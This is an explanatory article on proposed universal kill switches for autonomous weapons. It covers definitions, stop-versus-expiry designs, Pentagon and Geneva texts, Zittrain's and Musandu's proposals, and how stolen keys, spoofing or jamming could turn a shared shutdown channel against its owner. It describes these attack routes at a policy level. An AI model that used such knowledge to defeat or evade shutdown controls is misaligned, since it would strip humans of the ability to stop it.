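# Universal kill switches for autonomous weapons and the vulnerability they create

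## What is a universal kill switch for autonomous weapons?

A universal kill switch for autonomous weapons is a proposed means by which one authority could stop many such weapons at once, across units, types or owners. It is meant for cases where a weapon malfunctions, falls into enemy hands, is launched without authorization or keeps seeking targets after a ceasefire. The main objection is that an enemy who steals, forges or blocks the signal gains power over the whole force. The strength of both the proposal and the objection depends on which weapons count as autonomous, what a weapon does after it is stopped, and whose weapons the switch covers.

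### Which weapons count as autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is close to the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition, as Outlook India reports. A person still activates the weapon and usually sets where it may go and what kinds of targets it may attack, but no person chooses the specific target.

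An operator who is not on board controls a remotely piloted drone. Software may keep the aircraft level or highlight vehicles on a screen, but a person decides whether to fire.

Weapons that a human aims and software guides for the last seconds are a harder case. With the Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone in use in Ukraine, a human selects the target and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small flying bomb that can circle while it waits for a target), did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive. The Pentagon calls these weapons semi-autonomous. They look autonomous on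 video because nobody is steering at the moment of impact, but a person chose the target.

Resistance to jamming and sophistication are also unreliable signs of autonomy. Outlook India points out that a drone that can navigate by camera after losing its radio link may still need an operator to approve the target. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. In *'A moral red line'?*, Rabechault and Zamora quote a French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who counts even an anti-personnel mine as autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, and a simple pressure mine has no component that could receive an order to stop.

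The same hardware can also count as an autonomous weapon or not, depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that, in the field, the operator has had to make the final decision to engage or abort. The drone as marketed fits the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can step in and end an attack before damage becomes unacceptable. Such weapons have a kill switch by definition, but each operator can use it only on the weapons they supervise.

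The Congressional Research Service observes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Governments have come closer to one in *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, which meets under a UN weapons convention. The draft covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegates argued over the word "identify" during 2025, and its *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says the chair put the word back in the next draft. The word matters because a weapon that must perform all three functions to qualify can fall outside the definition if a person performs one of them.

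According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, a system still falls within the draft definition if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects in that class to attack. An instruction to attack "any tank in this valley" therefore does not count as a human choice of target. A law requiring kill switches on autonomous weapons would also need to specify whether it covers such systems.

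### A stop command or an expiring permission

A kill switch is anything that lets a person make a deployed weapon stop operating. It has two basic forms. A stop command is a message that makes the weapon stop, so the weapon keeps operating if no message arrives. An expiring permission is an authorisation that someone must renew, so the weapon stops at the end of the current period unless it receives a renewal.

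Suppose headquarters renews a patrol drone's permission every ten minutes, most recently at 10:20, and the radio fails at 10:23. The drone stops at 10:30, when its permission expires. A drone that stops only on command would keep looking for targets until its battery ran out or its mission ended. Expiring permission can be slower than a stop command, however. If a commander changes their mind just after a renewal, and the system has no separate stop command, the drone has almost ten more minutes in which to attack. A shorter renewal period reduces that delay but requires the radio link to work more often.

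Either form needs a command link, which is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries orders to a weapon. Some weapons may not have one. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Investigators concluded from the wreckage that people had sent the drone towards the area and that its onboard software had chosen what to strike. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) adds that the drone could operate without components for remote piloting. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Outlook India found no public Russian confirmation of it. If the officials and specialists are right, and if the drone carried no other receiver, no stop command could have reached it. At most, it could have had a time limit fixed before launch, which amounts to an expiring permission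 that nobody can renew.

The Pentagon already requires something like both forms for individual weapons. Its directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from an operator. This resembles a permission set in advance to expire. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate a system's functions, and the ability to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. These requirements apply to each system and its own operators. They do not imply a single order that reaches every system, which would be a much broader measure.

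There are also partial stops. An earlier version of the directive from the U.S. Department of Defense dealt with semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lost communications. Designers had to ensure that such a weapon would not go on to select and attack targets that no authorised operator had already chosen. Loss of the signal took away the power to choose a target but not the power to hit one. The 2023 text no longer contains the clause. (The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, Just Security reports.)

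### What "off" means

A weapon that has been switched off may still be moving at speed with explosives on board, so "off" needs a definition for each type of weapon.

The think tank CNAS (2021) describes an attack as a sequence of actions, including finding a target, tracking it, timing the shot and guiding the weapon in. Aborting interrupts that sequence but leaves the weapon able to begin another. Disarming prevents the warhead or gun from firing but leaves the vehicle running. Returning sends the weapon back to a place its owner controls, landing or idling stops it roughly where it is, and self-destruction wrecks it permanently.

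If an armed drone is a minute away from a convoy, an order to disarm will stop the warhead from detonating, but the drone may still hit the convoy with the force of its own weight. An order to abort turns it away, but it can then circle and select another target unless the order also removes its authority to attack. An order to return works if the drone has enough battery to get home and a way of finding it, but a drone designed for a one-way trip may have neither. If it does return with a live warhead, its own side has to deal with that. Landing may leave the drone in enemy territory with its electronics intact. Self-destruction keeps the electronics out of enemy hands, but it causes falling debris and can't be reversed if the order was a mistake. Cutting the motor, the closest equivalent to an ordinary off switch, makes the drone crash.

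A drone boat is easier to stop safely because it floats. After its engine stops, a crew may collect it, but somebody else may get there first. A current can also carry it into a shipping lane, so an idle boat packed with explosives needs disarming as well. Returning may take hours, during which the boat remains a target and, unless disarmed, a threat. Self-destruction in open sea may harm nobody, but beside a tanker or in a harbour it could do the damage that the stop was meant to prevent.

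For a fixed gun that shoots down incoming rockets over a base, most of these distinctions disappear. The gun has nowhere to return to. Disarming and idling both stop it from firing, and the crew can bring it back into action afterwards. Aborting stops fire at one target but cannot recall rounds already in the air. Self-destruction makes little sense because the gun is next to the people it protects. The Pentagon exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend installations against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects rather than people and meet other conditions. A human may be too slow to respond to such attacks, so a gun that stops firing during one leaves the base exposed.

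One order to a mixed force therefore has to produce different actions in different weapons, and designers have to choose most of those actions before deployment. The right action also depends on the reason for the order. In a ceasefire, the owner will want the weapons back, so the action should be reversible, such as returning or idling. If a weapon has been captured, the owner will want it disabled permanently.

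### Universal across what?

People use "universal" in three senses, and arguments about kill switches often slide from one to another.

A force-wide switch covers all of one force's autonomous weapons, whatever their type. An army's headquarters, for example, could stop every autonomous weapon the army has in the field. Proposals that address malfunction or unauthorised launch use the term in this sense, since the force that owns the weapons also holds the switch.

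With an industry-wide switch, every manufacturer would have to build remote shutdown into its weapons, whoever bought them. Proposals about capture and resale involve this kind of switch. It is also the closest to the suggestion by Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, that weapons should carry kill switches in case they end up with the wrong people. If the manufacturer or the supplying government held the switch, the buyer would go to war with weapons that someone else could turn off.

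A worldwide switch covers all states' weapons. Enforcing a ceasefire or an arms-control treaty by signal would require such a switch, at least among the states that sign, and far more agreement than governments have reached. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that states at the UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 gave themselves two years to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons and made no commitment to binding rules. The convention under which they met works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The ICRC wanted stronger rules, with a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such a ban would bind governments but would not install a kill switch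 in any weapon.

A serious objection to a worldwide switch is that no state would let a rival hold the key to its arsenal. This objection doesn't apply to a force-wide switch, but with either kind, a thief who had the key could stop an entire army.

### Keys, false signals and two kinds of error

A key is a secret, in practice a long number, that lets its holder issue orders a weapon will accept. Headquarters might use its key to compute a short code and attach it to the word "stop". Authentication is the check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. If two stop orders reach a drone and only one carries a valid code, the drone acts on that one and ignores the other. The check shows only that the sender had the key, so the drone would also act on an order from someone who stole it.

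Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. For instance, a transmitter on shore might imitate navigation satellites so that a drone boat miscalculates its position by two miles. Jamming is a cruder method that uses interference to keep a signal from getting through, and it requires no key. The Pentagon lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of weapon failure, along with human error and faulty code.

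A kill switch can fail in two ways. A false stop is a shutdown that the rightful authority did not intend, whether hostile or accidental. For example, an officer running an exercise might select "all units" instead of "training units" and bring down drones on a real patrol. A missed stop is a shutdown that was ordered or needed but did not happen. For example, a drone behind a ridge might not receive the stop command for a noon ceasefire and attack at ten past. Jamming can cause either error. It can cause a missed stop if the weapon keeps operating until it receives a stop command, and a false stop if the weapon shuts down when its permission to operate expires without being renewed.

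Armed forces will consider a false stop harmful. The Pentagon's definition of failure includes any loss of intended function, and its directive says that minimising failure does not mean getting risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets". A false stop disables only one drone if each has its own switch, but with a force-wide switch the officer's mistake at the menu could ground every drone the army has in the air.

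## Who has proposed remote shutdown, and for what purpose?

Most proposals for remote shutdown address only one or two of four dangers: malfunction, capture, unauthorised use and a change of circumstances such as a ceasefire. A switch that suits one danger can be useless against another. For example, an operator who sees a drone turn towards the wrong convoy needs a switch that works within seconds, while an army that has lost tanks to insurgents needs one that still works weeks later, after the insurgents have had time to tamper with the vehicles.

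### Captured weapons: Zittrain's case

Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued for kill switches in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, citing weapons captured by the insurgent group ISIS. In the summer of 2014, ISIS took the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of equipment that the United States had supplied to Iraq, including Humvees, helicopters, anti-aircraft cannons and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS paraded the weapons, then used them to take the Mosul Dam from outgunned Kurdish defenders. The United States responded with air strikes and sent the Kurds more arms.

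Zittrain compares the tanks with phones. He reports that thefts plummeted the year Apple introduced a remote kill switch for lost and stolen iPhones, and he asks why a weapon that thieves can turn against its rightful owner shouldn't have one too. The comparison works for resale, because a locked phone is worth little to a buyer and a missile that will soon stop working should fetch less in an arms bazaar. It works less well for war, because a phone thief gains nothing by locking other people's phones, while an army would gain a great deal by locking its enemy's tanks.

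Zittrain himself worries that a kill switch might fail when it is needed. He worries more that it might activate when it should not, for example because an enemy has hacked it. He also explains that tanks start with a plain switch instead of a key because soldiers can easily lose a key on a battlefield, and designers preferred the risk of theft to a tank that its own crew could not start. But he argues that engineers can now do better than the ignition key, which was the best technology of 1949.

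He mainly proposes an expiring permission. Any weapon with onboard electronics could have an expiry date, after which it would work only if it received a coded "renew" signal from one of several satellites overhead. Renewals would go out routinely unless, say, someone had stolen the weapon. Digital signatures would let the weapon check that a renewal was genuine without containing the secret needed to create one, so someone who captured the weapon and took it apart would not find that secret.

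He offers two precedents. One is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from activating an American nuclear weapon without the right codes. The other is the protocols for flying military drones remotely, which engineers had increasingly protected against hijacking. Both show that weapons can check codes. But a permissive action link locks a weapon its owners hope never to use, whereas a tank crew may need to start the engine several times a day under fire.

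To disable only the stolen vehicles at Mosul, the Iraqi government would also have needed separate renewals for each vehicle or batch, and an accurate list of what it had lost, in the middle of a rout. Withholding renewals from every tank at once would have stopped the divisions that were still fighting. ISIS could have used the stolen tanks until their current permission ran out. The Humvees might have lasted longer, since a mechanic may be able to bypass an electronic lock on a simple truck.

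Zittrain considers three possible holders of the switch. The simplest choice is whoever first received the weapons. The Iraqi government could then have disabled the vehicles in the ISIS parade, and the Libyan government could have kept jetliners at Tripoli's overrun airport from taking off on terrorist missions. A more radical choice is the government that supplied the weapons, an arrangement that would turn them from a product into a service. That government could disable weapons held by the buyer as well as by a thief. Zittrain expects many buyers would go elsewhere, though some might find no other willing seller.

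He also imagines a switch that only a vote of the UN Security Council could trigger. He concedes that China or Russia would usually veto its use, but says the Council might agree in a case like al Qaeda, against which it already had an arms embargo. This proposal comes closest to the worldwide sense of "universal", although it would cover only weapons whose makers had built the switch in.

Zittrain also worries about exports. If governments believed they could always switch weapons off later, they might supply more of them. If people then found easy ways around the switches, the world would have more weapons and no more control over them than before. He therefore concludes only that kill switches are "worth a serious look".

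Zittrain was writing about weapons in general, and most of his examples have crews, which affects how far his argument applies to autonomous weapons. If a crewed tank fails to receive a stop signal, its crew can still hear about a ceasefire on an ordinary radio and hold fire. An autonomous drone has nobody on board to do this, so a missed signal is more dangerous. A false stop may do less harm, because it endangers only the people relying on the drone, whereas it would strand a tank crew in the middle of a battle. Zittrain also had no need to discuss weapons that choose the wrong target by themselves, the danger that most concerns the people who write rules for autonomous weapons.

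### A switch inside the weapon

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a "codified key" scheme specifically for lethal autonomous weapons. The weapon generates a new key from its sensor data every time it senses a target, rather than using a secret key held by a commander. Each key records the time, the weapon's identity, what the sensors detected, whether the target appears hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, and details such as remaining fuel. The key then triggers one of fourteen rules, some of which start an attack while others prevent or end one.

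Several rules amount to kill switches. A disarmament rule disables the onboard weapons if the vehicle can no longer move, or if civilians or other non-hostile people capture it. Two self-destruct rules destroy the weapon, one if it can no longer move and the other if hostile forces capture it. An override rule cancels an action that the weapon has selected but not yet started or finished, and makes the weapon wait for a new key. Another rule covers misidentification. In Musandu's example, a missile is flying towards a target identified as a man planting a roadside bomb, detects that the target is a toddler playing marbles, and aborts.

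The rules for a weapon that cannot move appear to conflict. If a key triggers more than one rule, Musandu's control module treats this as a "key clash", cancels any pending action, and waits for the next key. If the rules are read literally, a robot with a broken track triggers both the disarmament rule and a self-destruct rule, so it may do neither. The next key would report the same broken track, so the clash would recur. A designer could fix this by ranking the rules, but the problem shows how easily a safety mechanism with many triggers can block itself.

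More fundamentally, the weapon has to determine on its own when to stop. To choose between disarming and blowing itself up, it must determine whether its captors are hostile. If it misidentifies farmers as fighters, it explodes next to them. The same sensors that caused a mistaken attack would also have to detect the mistake. The main advantage of an external stop command is that a person watching a video feed might notice what the weapon had missed.

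Musandu also anticipates what he calls induced attacks, in which tampering with or deceiving the switch makes the weapon fire. The risk arises because his switch turns the weapon on as well as off. If it could only turn the weapon off, a successful attacker could do no more than stop the weapon when it should keep running. Musandu did not write the software, and he reports no trials.

Musandu proposes a ceasefire rule that works in conjunction with a command centre. In his example, a robot uses its time-stamps to detect that a ceasefire timetable has come into effect. If an army loaded the same timetable into all its weapons beforehand, they could all stop at noon without receiving a signal then. But if the two sides agreed a ceasefire an hour after launch, the weapons already in the air would still need a message.

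### Malfunction: what the Pentagon requires

American policy is concerned above all with weapons that do something their operators did not intend. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that this policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for them, including the deactivation requirements already described.

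The requirement that covers AI systems showing unintended behaviour comes from the "governable" principle, one of the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. In 2023 the United States included similar wording in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that other governments could endorse. The declaration is looser. It calls for safeguards against failure and gives disengaging or deactivating a system as an example of how states might respond.

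"Unintended behaviour" does not cover a drone that an enemy captures and sends against its former owners, because the drone is still working as its designers intended. It may also not cover a drone that attacks a tank ten minutes after a ceasefire, since the drone may be doing what its operator asked of it that morning. The directive's general requirement for deactivation procedures helps in the ceasefire case if the operator can still reach the drone. It does little about capture, because the procedures are for the weapon's own trained operators.

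A draft bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) would go slightly further by requiring human operators to keep a means to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" whose behaviour was unintended or illegal. Including illegal behaviour would cover a weapon that works as designed but attacks something the law protects, such as a hospital that matches the weapon's description of a military building.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the update to the directive. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the memorandum also called for AI systems that are steerable, controllable and protected from unauthorised interference. Those aims can conflict, since an intruder might use the same channel that makes a weapon easier to control from a distance. The Pentagon's deadline for the update was early September. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under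 existing law, the Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. Congress must also be told about any waiver, so the Pentagon cannot quietly exempt a weapon from the directive's requirements.

Other changes at the Pentagon would make the ability to stop a weapon more important. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not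 select or strike targets autonomously. But if the doctrine's forecast comes true, the person monitoring a weapon will no longer approve each attack, and their main remaining role will be to stop attacks.

### Human control: the Geneva texts

States in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which has been drafting elements of a possible agreement in Geneva, have treated shutdown as one part of human control. The group's December 2025 draft says states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a state could follow this advice without giving anyone a way to shut the weapon down remotely. A drone with no radio receiver would qualify if a timer deactivated it after two hours, even if its operator realised after ten minutes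 that it was heading for a school and could not stop it.

A shorter version appeared in the draft that states took into their last round of talks. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty's statement to the meeting on 1 September, listed the parts of paragraph 36 that the organisation wanted states to keep. These included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, a responsible chain of command, limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, and an assurance that only a human can change its target and mission parameters. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also urged states to keep the detail in that paragraph.

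The text was still changing days before states adopted the final report in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch does not list deactivation among the cuts, which is some reason to think the measure survived, but a short list of cuts is weak evidence for what the remaining text requires.

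The loss of "design and development" matters for a kill switch regardless of what happened to the deactivation clause, because an army cannot easily add a secure receiver to a drone after the factory has sealed it. A duty that applies only when someone uses the weapon takes effect after the easiest time to install a switch. A state could still meet that duty by refusing to use any weapon without a switch, but manufacturers would have less reason to include one from the start.

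The text is also not binding, as Reuters reports in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that the text creates no new legal obligations, and that its references to human control do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a drone could still comply if it lost contact for part of its flight and nobody could stop it during that time.

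The United States has long resisted wording of this kind. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes consistent American opposition to fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", and Reuters reports that in September Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. The dispute is more about whether an international text should set the standard, and Reuters says that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines. Washington probably does not object to off switches themselves, since the Pentagon's own directive already requires a way to deactivate weapons.

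The review conference in November 2026 did not settle that dispute. Seven countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. When the two-year extension of the talks ends in 2028, the expert group is to recommend whether any instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports. Until then, any duty to build or use a kill switch will come from national rules.

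### Anduril's kill switch

Manufacturers may also install a kill switch without waiting for a treaty. In 2025 Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, said that all of the company's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a human operator intervene if necessary (CBS News, *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*). He was responding to people who find autonomous weapons frightening, so he was presumably thinking of a weapon that does something its operator does not want.

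CBS News reports what the switch is for but not how it works. How much protection it gives depends on whether the weapon waits for a stop command or needs renewed permission, what it does when it stops, how it recognises its operator, and whether Anduril keeps any access after a sale. Anduril's access matters because Luckey wants the United States to become "the world gun store" and arm its allies. If only the operator can use the switch, a foreign buyer controls it, as in the simplest of Zittrain's arrangements. If Anduril or the American government can use it too, the buyer has the kind of weapon that Zittrain thought many customers would refuse.

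Anduril's Dive XL, an autonomous submarine, shows why "all" needs some explanation. Luckey told CBS News that it could spend months on a mission without anyone communicating with it, listening for particular signals and then fleeing, hiding or following. While it is out of contact, no operator can send it a stop command. It could come up at set times to check for orders, or go home when a time limit expired, and Anduril might reasonably call either arrangement a kill switch. But an operator who wanted to stop it might have to wait days for its next check. That delay is easier to accept for the listening mission Luckey described than for an armed submarine with permission to attack.

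### One system or all of them?

Like the Pentagon's directive, the other official texts call only for people to be able to stop a given weapon. The Senate bill assigns this task to human operators, while the Geneva drafts do not specify who does it. A state could satisfy the drafts with a button on each operator's console, a button at headquarters, or, under the December version, timers alone. None of these texts requires a universal switch, but their wording would not prevent an army from building one.

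An army could still move towards a central switch for practical reasons. Luckey hopes that one person will be able to command 100 aircraft. If that person had to stop them one at a time, at five seconds each, the last would keep operating for more than eight minutes after the order to cease fire. An army that took "in a timely manner" seriously would want a single command to stop the whole group, and could then easily extend it to the next group.

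Armies already pass ceasefire orders down a chain of command, and they could do the same with autonomous weapons. Headquarters could order twenty operators to stop five aircraft each. At five seconds per aircraft, every operator would finish within half a minute of receiving the order. Passing the order on would add some time, but no single key would have to work on all 100 aircraft.

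## Why can a shutdown channel make a weapon less secure?

If an army stops 100 aircraft by passing the order to twenty operators, an enemy who takes over one operator's channel can stop only five of them. If headquarters can stop all 100 with a single order, so can anyone else who learns to send that order. The security argument against a universal kill switch generalises from this case. It has four premises:

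1. The weapon must obey a remote order to stop.
2. Whoever obtains the means of giving that order can give it.
3. If many weapons share a switch, one compromise affects all of them.
4. An enemy at war will spend heavily to get control of such a switch.

If all four premises are true, the switch gives an enemy a new way to disable the whole force at once. An army might still want the switch, because it also prevents harm and the risk may be small. The size of the risk depends on how far each premise holds for a particular weapon.

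### Must the weapon obey?

A stop command is useless unless the weapon reliably carries it out. Designers could allow exceptions, but every exception that blocks an enemy's stop command also blocks some legitimate ones. For example, a gun defending a base could be designed to ignore the command while rockets were coming in. The gun cannot distinguish the owner's commands from those sent with a stolen key, so an enemy with the key could not stop it during an attack, but neither could the owner, even if it had misidentified an airliner as a rocket.

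The security argument does not apply to a weapon whose only shutdown mechanism is a time limit fixed before launch, because it has no stop command to steal.

If weapons need their permission renewed to keep working, a stolen key can only keep them running, so an enemy who wants to stop them would jam the renewals instead. Zittrain's essay in Scientific American mentions an analyst's related suggestion to build GPS limits into Stinger anti-aircraft missiles for Syrian rebels, so the missiles would be useless outside that war. A reader pointed out the difficulty in a comment on *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a short blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier that linked to the essay. If the missile needs GPS to work, the Syrian government can disable it with a jammer. If it works without GPS, a terrorist elsewhere can use a jammer to escape the limit.

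Many weapons already accept remote orders, and for them the added risk may be small. If an operator can redirect a drone or call off its attack, an enemy who takes over the link can already make the drone useless. The added risk is larger for a drone that could otherwise operate without a link. Armies want autonomy partly because it lets drones keep working under jamming, but a drone that must receive a stop command has a receiver that an enemy can exploit. The risk is also larger if the stop command reaches more drones than existing orders do. An enemy who takes over the link of an operator with five drones controls only those five, but if the same radios carry a force-wide stop command, the enemy could disable every drone in the force.

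### Who can give the order?

Zittrain proposes digital signatures to address the fear of hacking, and he is right that the technology is sound. Nobody knows a practical way to forge a well-designed signature without the private key, which stays at headquarters. An enemy would therefore do better to target the people and machines that handle the key.

*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a paper by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, is about government access to encrypted data, but much of it applies to any valuable key. An organisation that holds one may employ somebody who abuses or leaks it, or may lack the competence to keep attackers out. Security engineers would normally store such a key offline or split it among several holders, but according to the paper, neither is practical if the police need access quickly.

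How exposed a weapon's shutdown key must be depends on the reason for the stop. An order to stop a malfunctioning drone has to go out in seconds, so the key that authorizes it must sit in a machine that is switched on and connected. If two governments agree in the morning to a ceasefire at noon, officers have time to fetch parts of a key from separate safes. A switch built for both purposes has to keep its key online for emergencies, which leaves the key more exposed to attackers.

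The commands and software also need protection, along with the key. In a 2010 paper on electricity meters that suppliers can switch off remotely, Anderson and Fuloria say that a "strategic vulnerability" is created by the combination of the commands that cut the supply, the software that runs in the meters, and the keys that authenticate both. In a drone, someone who could install new software might not need the stop key, because the software could change what the drone does when no order has arrived. A proposed off switch for AI chips has a similar weakness. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), outsiders could trust its security only after investigating the design, the manufacturing and the process that puts keys into the chips.

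Even sound authentication doesn't limit the damage once someone has stolen the key. Abelson and colleagues write that if police keys opened everything, an attacker who got hold of them "would enjoy the same privilege".

### One key or a thousand

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables many units together because they share a component, key or program. Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, and an enemy has a 1% chance of compromising any given key over some period. The army could give each weapon its own key, give one key to each group of 100, or use a single key for all 1,000. If the keys fail independently, the results are as follows:

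| Arrangement | Average number of weapons lost | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate keys | 10 | more than 99.99% | effectively zero |
| 10 keys, 100 weapons each | 10 | about 9.6% | one in 100 billion billion |
| One shared key | 10 | 1% | 1% |

The average loss is 10 weapons in every row. If each of the 1,000 weapons has its own key and a 1% chance of being lost, the army will almost certainly lose a few, but the chance of losing even 30 is less than one in a million. If all 1,000 share one key, the army will probably lose none, but it has a 1% chance of losing them all.

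Someone who cared only about the average number of weapons lost would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. The case for separate keys assumes that losing all 1,000 weapons is more than 100 times as bad as losing ten. That is very plausible in a battle. Armies expect some losses, and 990 drones can cover for ten that drop out, but if all 1,000 stop in the same minute, none are left to cover. It is less obvious on a quiet border. If every patrol drone landed one afternoon and took off again the next morning, the harm might be no more than 100 times that of ten drones doing so.

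The figures for separate keys also assume that the keys fail independently. If the army stores all 1,000 keys on one computer, and an enemy has a 0.5% chance of breaking into it, the chance of losing every key is at least 0.5%, however many there are. A flaw in the program that checks signatures would have the same effect if every weapon runs that program. Abelson and colleagues give the example of numerous American agencies that lost sensitive data because they all relied on the insecure systems of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency. An army that wants the protection of separate keys therefore has to separate the storage, the software and the people as well.

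### How hard will an enemy try?

The chance of compromise in these calculations was 1% for every key, but a shared key is worth far more to an enemy. If a drone costs $50,000, the key to one drone lets an enemy disable $50,000 worth of equipment. A key to 1,000 of them lets the enemy disable $50 million worth, and perhaps win the battle. If the enemy therefore tries harder to get the shared key, and this raises the chance of compromise from 1% to 5%, the average loss rises from 10 weapons to 50. The shared key is then worse than separate keys on average as well as in the worst case.

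An off switch can be useful to an attacker for reasons that have little to do with why its owner wants it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010) explains that Britain's energy companies wanted remote off switches in 47 million meters so that they could move customers who didn't pay onto prepayment without going to court. The same switches might let a hostile country cut off Britain's electricity.

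However, the owner of a shared key can also concentrate its defences. One vault is easier to guard than 1,000, and an army that spent its whole security budget on that vault might push the chance of compromise below 1%. Nobody has measured whether this outweighs the extra effort attackers would put into stealing a shared key. In a war between major states, the attackers' effort probably matters more, particularly if the key has to be online. A poorly funded insurgent group may be unable to attack the key at all, and even a rich enemy may prefer to shoot drones down or jam them if that costs less.

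An enemy who stops a whole force also reveals that the switch is compromised. Another reader commenting on Schneier's post predicted that this would work only once, because the surviving troops would then disable the switch in their own weapons. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound, and an enemy who understood it would save a stolen key for a decisive moment. Years without a false stop would then tell the owner little about whether the key was safe. (The US Strategic Air Command's refusal to accept a destruct command for its nuclear missiles reflected a similar fear.)

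### When is a switch worth having?

The security argument is about only one side of the decision. A switch is worth having if

**chance that a stop is needed × chance that it works × harm averted > chance of a false stop × cost of a false stop**

where all the chances cover the same period. The numbers below are invented to show how the condition behaves. They measure harm in deaths, and compare a year of peacetime patrol with one major battle.

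| | Peacetime patrol | Major battle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a stop is needed | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that it works | 90% | 50% |
| Deaths averted if it works | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected deaths averted** | **1.8** | **2.5** |
| Chance of a false stop | 1% | 5% |
| Deaths caused by a false stop | 2 | 2,000 |
| **Expected deaths caused** | **0.02** | **100** |

On patrol the switch averts 90 times as many deaths as it causes, but in the battle it causes 40 times as many as it averts. A stop is needed more often in the battle, but jamming makes it less likely to work, and an enemy is trying to cause a false one. The biggest change is in the harm from a false stop, since troops who depend on the drones may be overrun without them. Better authentication alone would not reverse the result. If it cut the chance of a false stop from 5% to 1%, the switch would still cause 20 expected deaths and avert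 2.5. The chance would have to fall below one in 800 for the switch to avert more deaths than it causes.

A different assumption about malfunctions could reverse this conclusion. Weapons that run the same targeting software can all fail in the same way at once, and this risk of common-mode failure is also a reason to want a universal switch. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw makes the whole force turn on its own side, and that stopping it would save 5,000 people. A switch that works half the time would then avert 125 deaths on average, more than the 100 it causes. If the chance of such a flaw is only 1%, the switch would avert 25 deaths and would again not be worth having. The case for a universal switch in wartime therefore depends heavily on how likely the owner thinks a force-wide malfunction is, and testing may reveal little about something so rare.

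Both sides of the condition should include only what the universal switch adds. If twenty operators can already stop 100 aircraft within half a minute of receiving an order, the switch's benefit is only the harm it prevents by stopping them sooner, or by stopping aircraft whose operators are dead or out of contact. Likewise, if an enemy could already stop some of the aircraft by taking over their ordinary links, that risk should be excluded from the risk the switch adds.

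### The dispute over encrypted data

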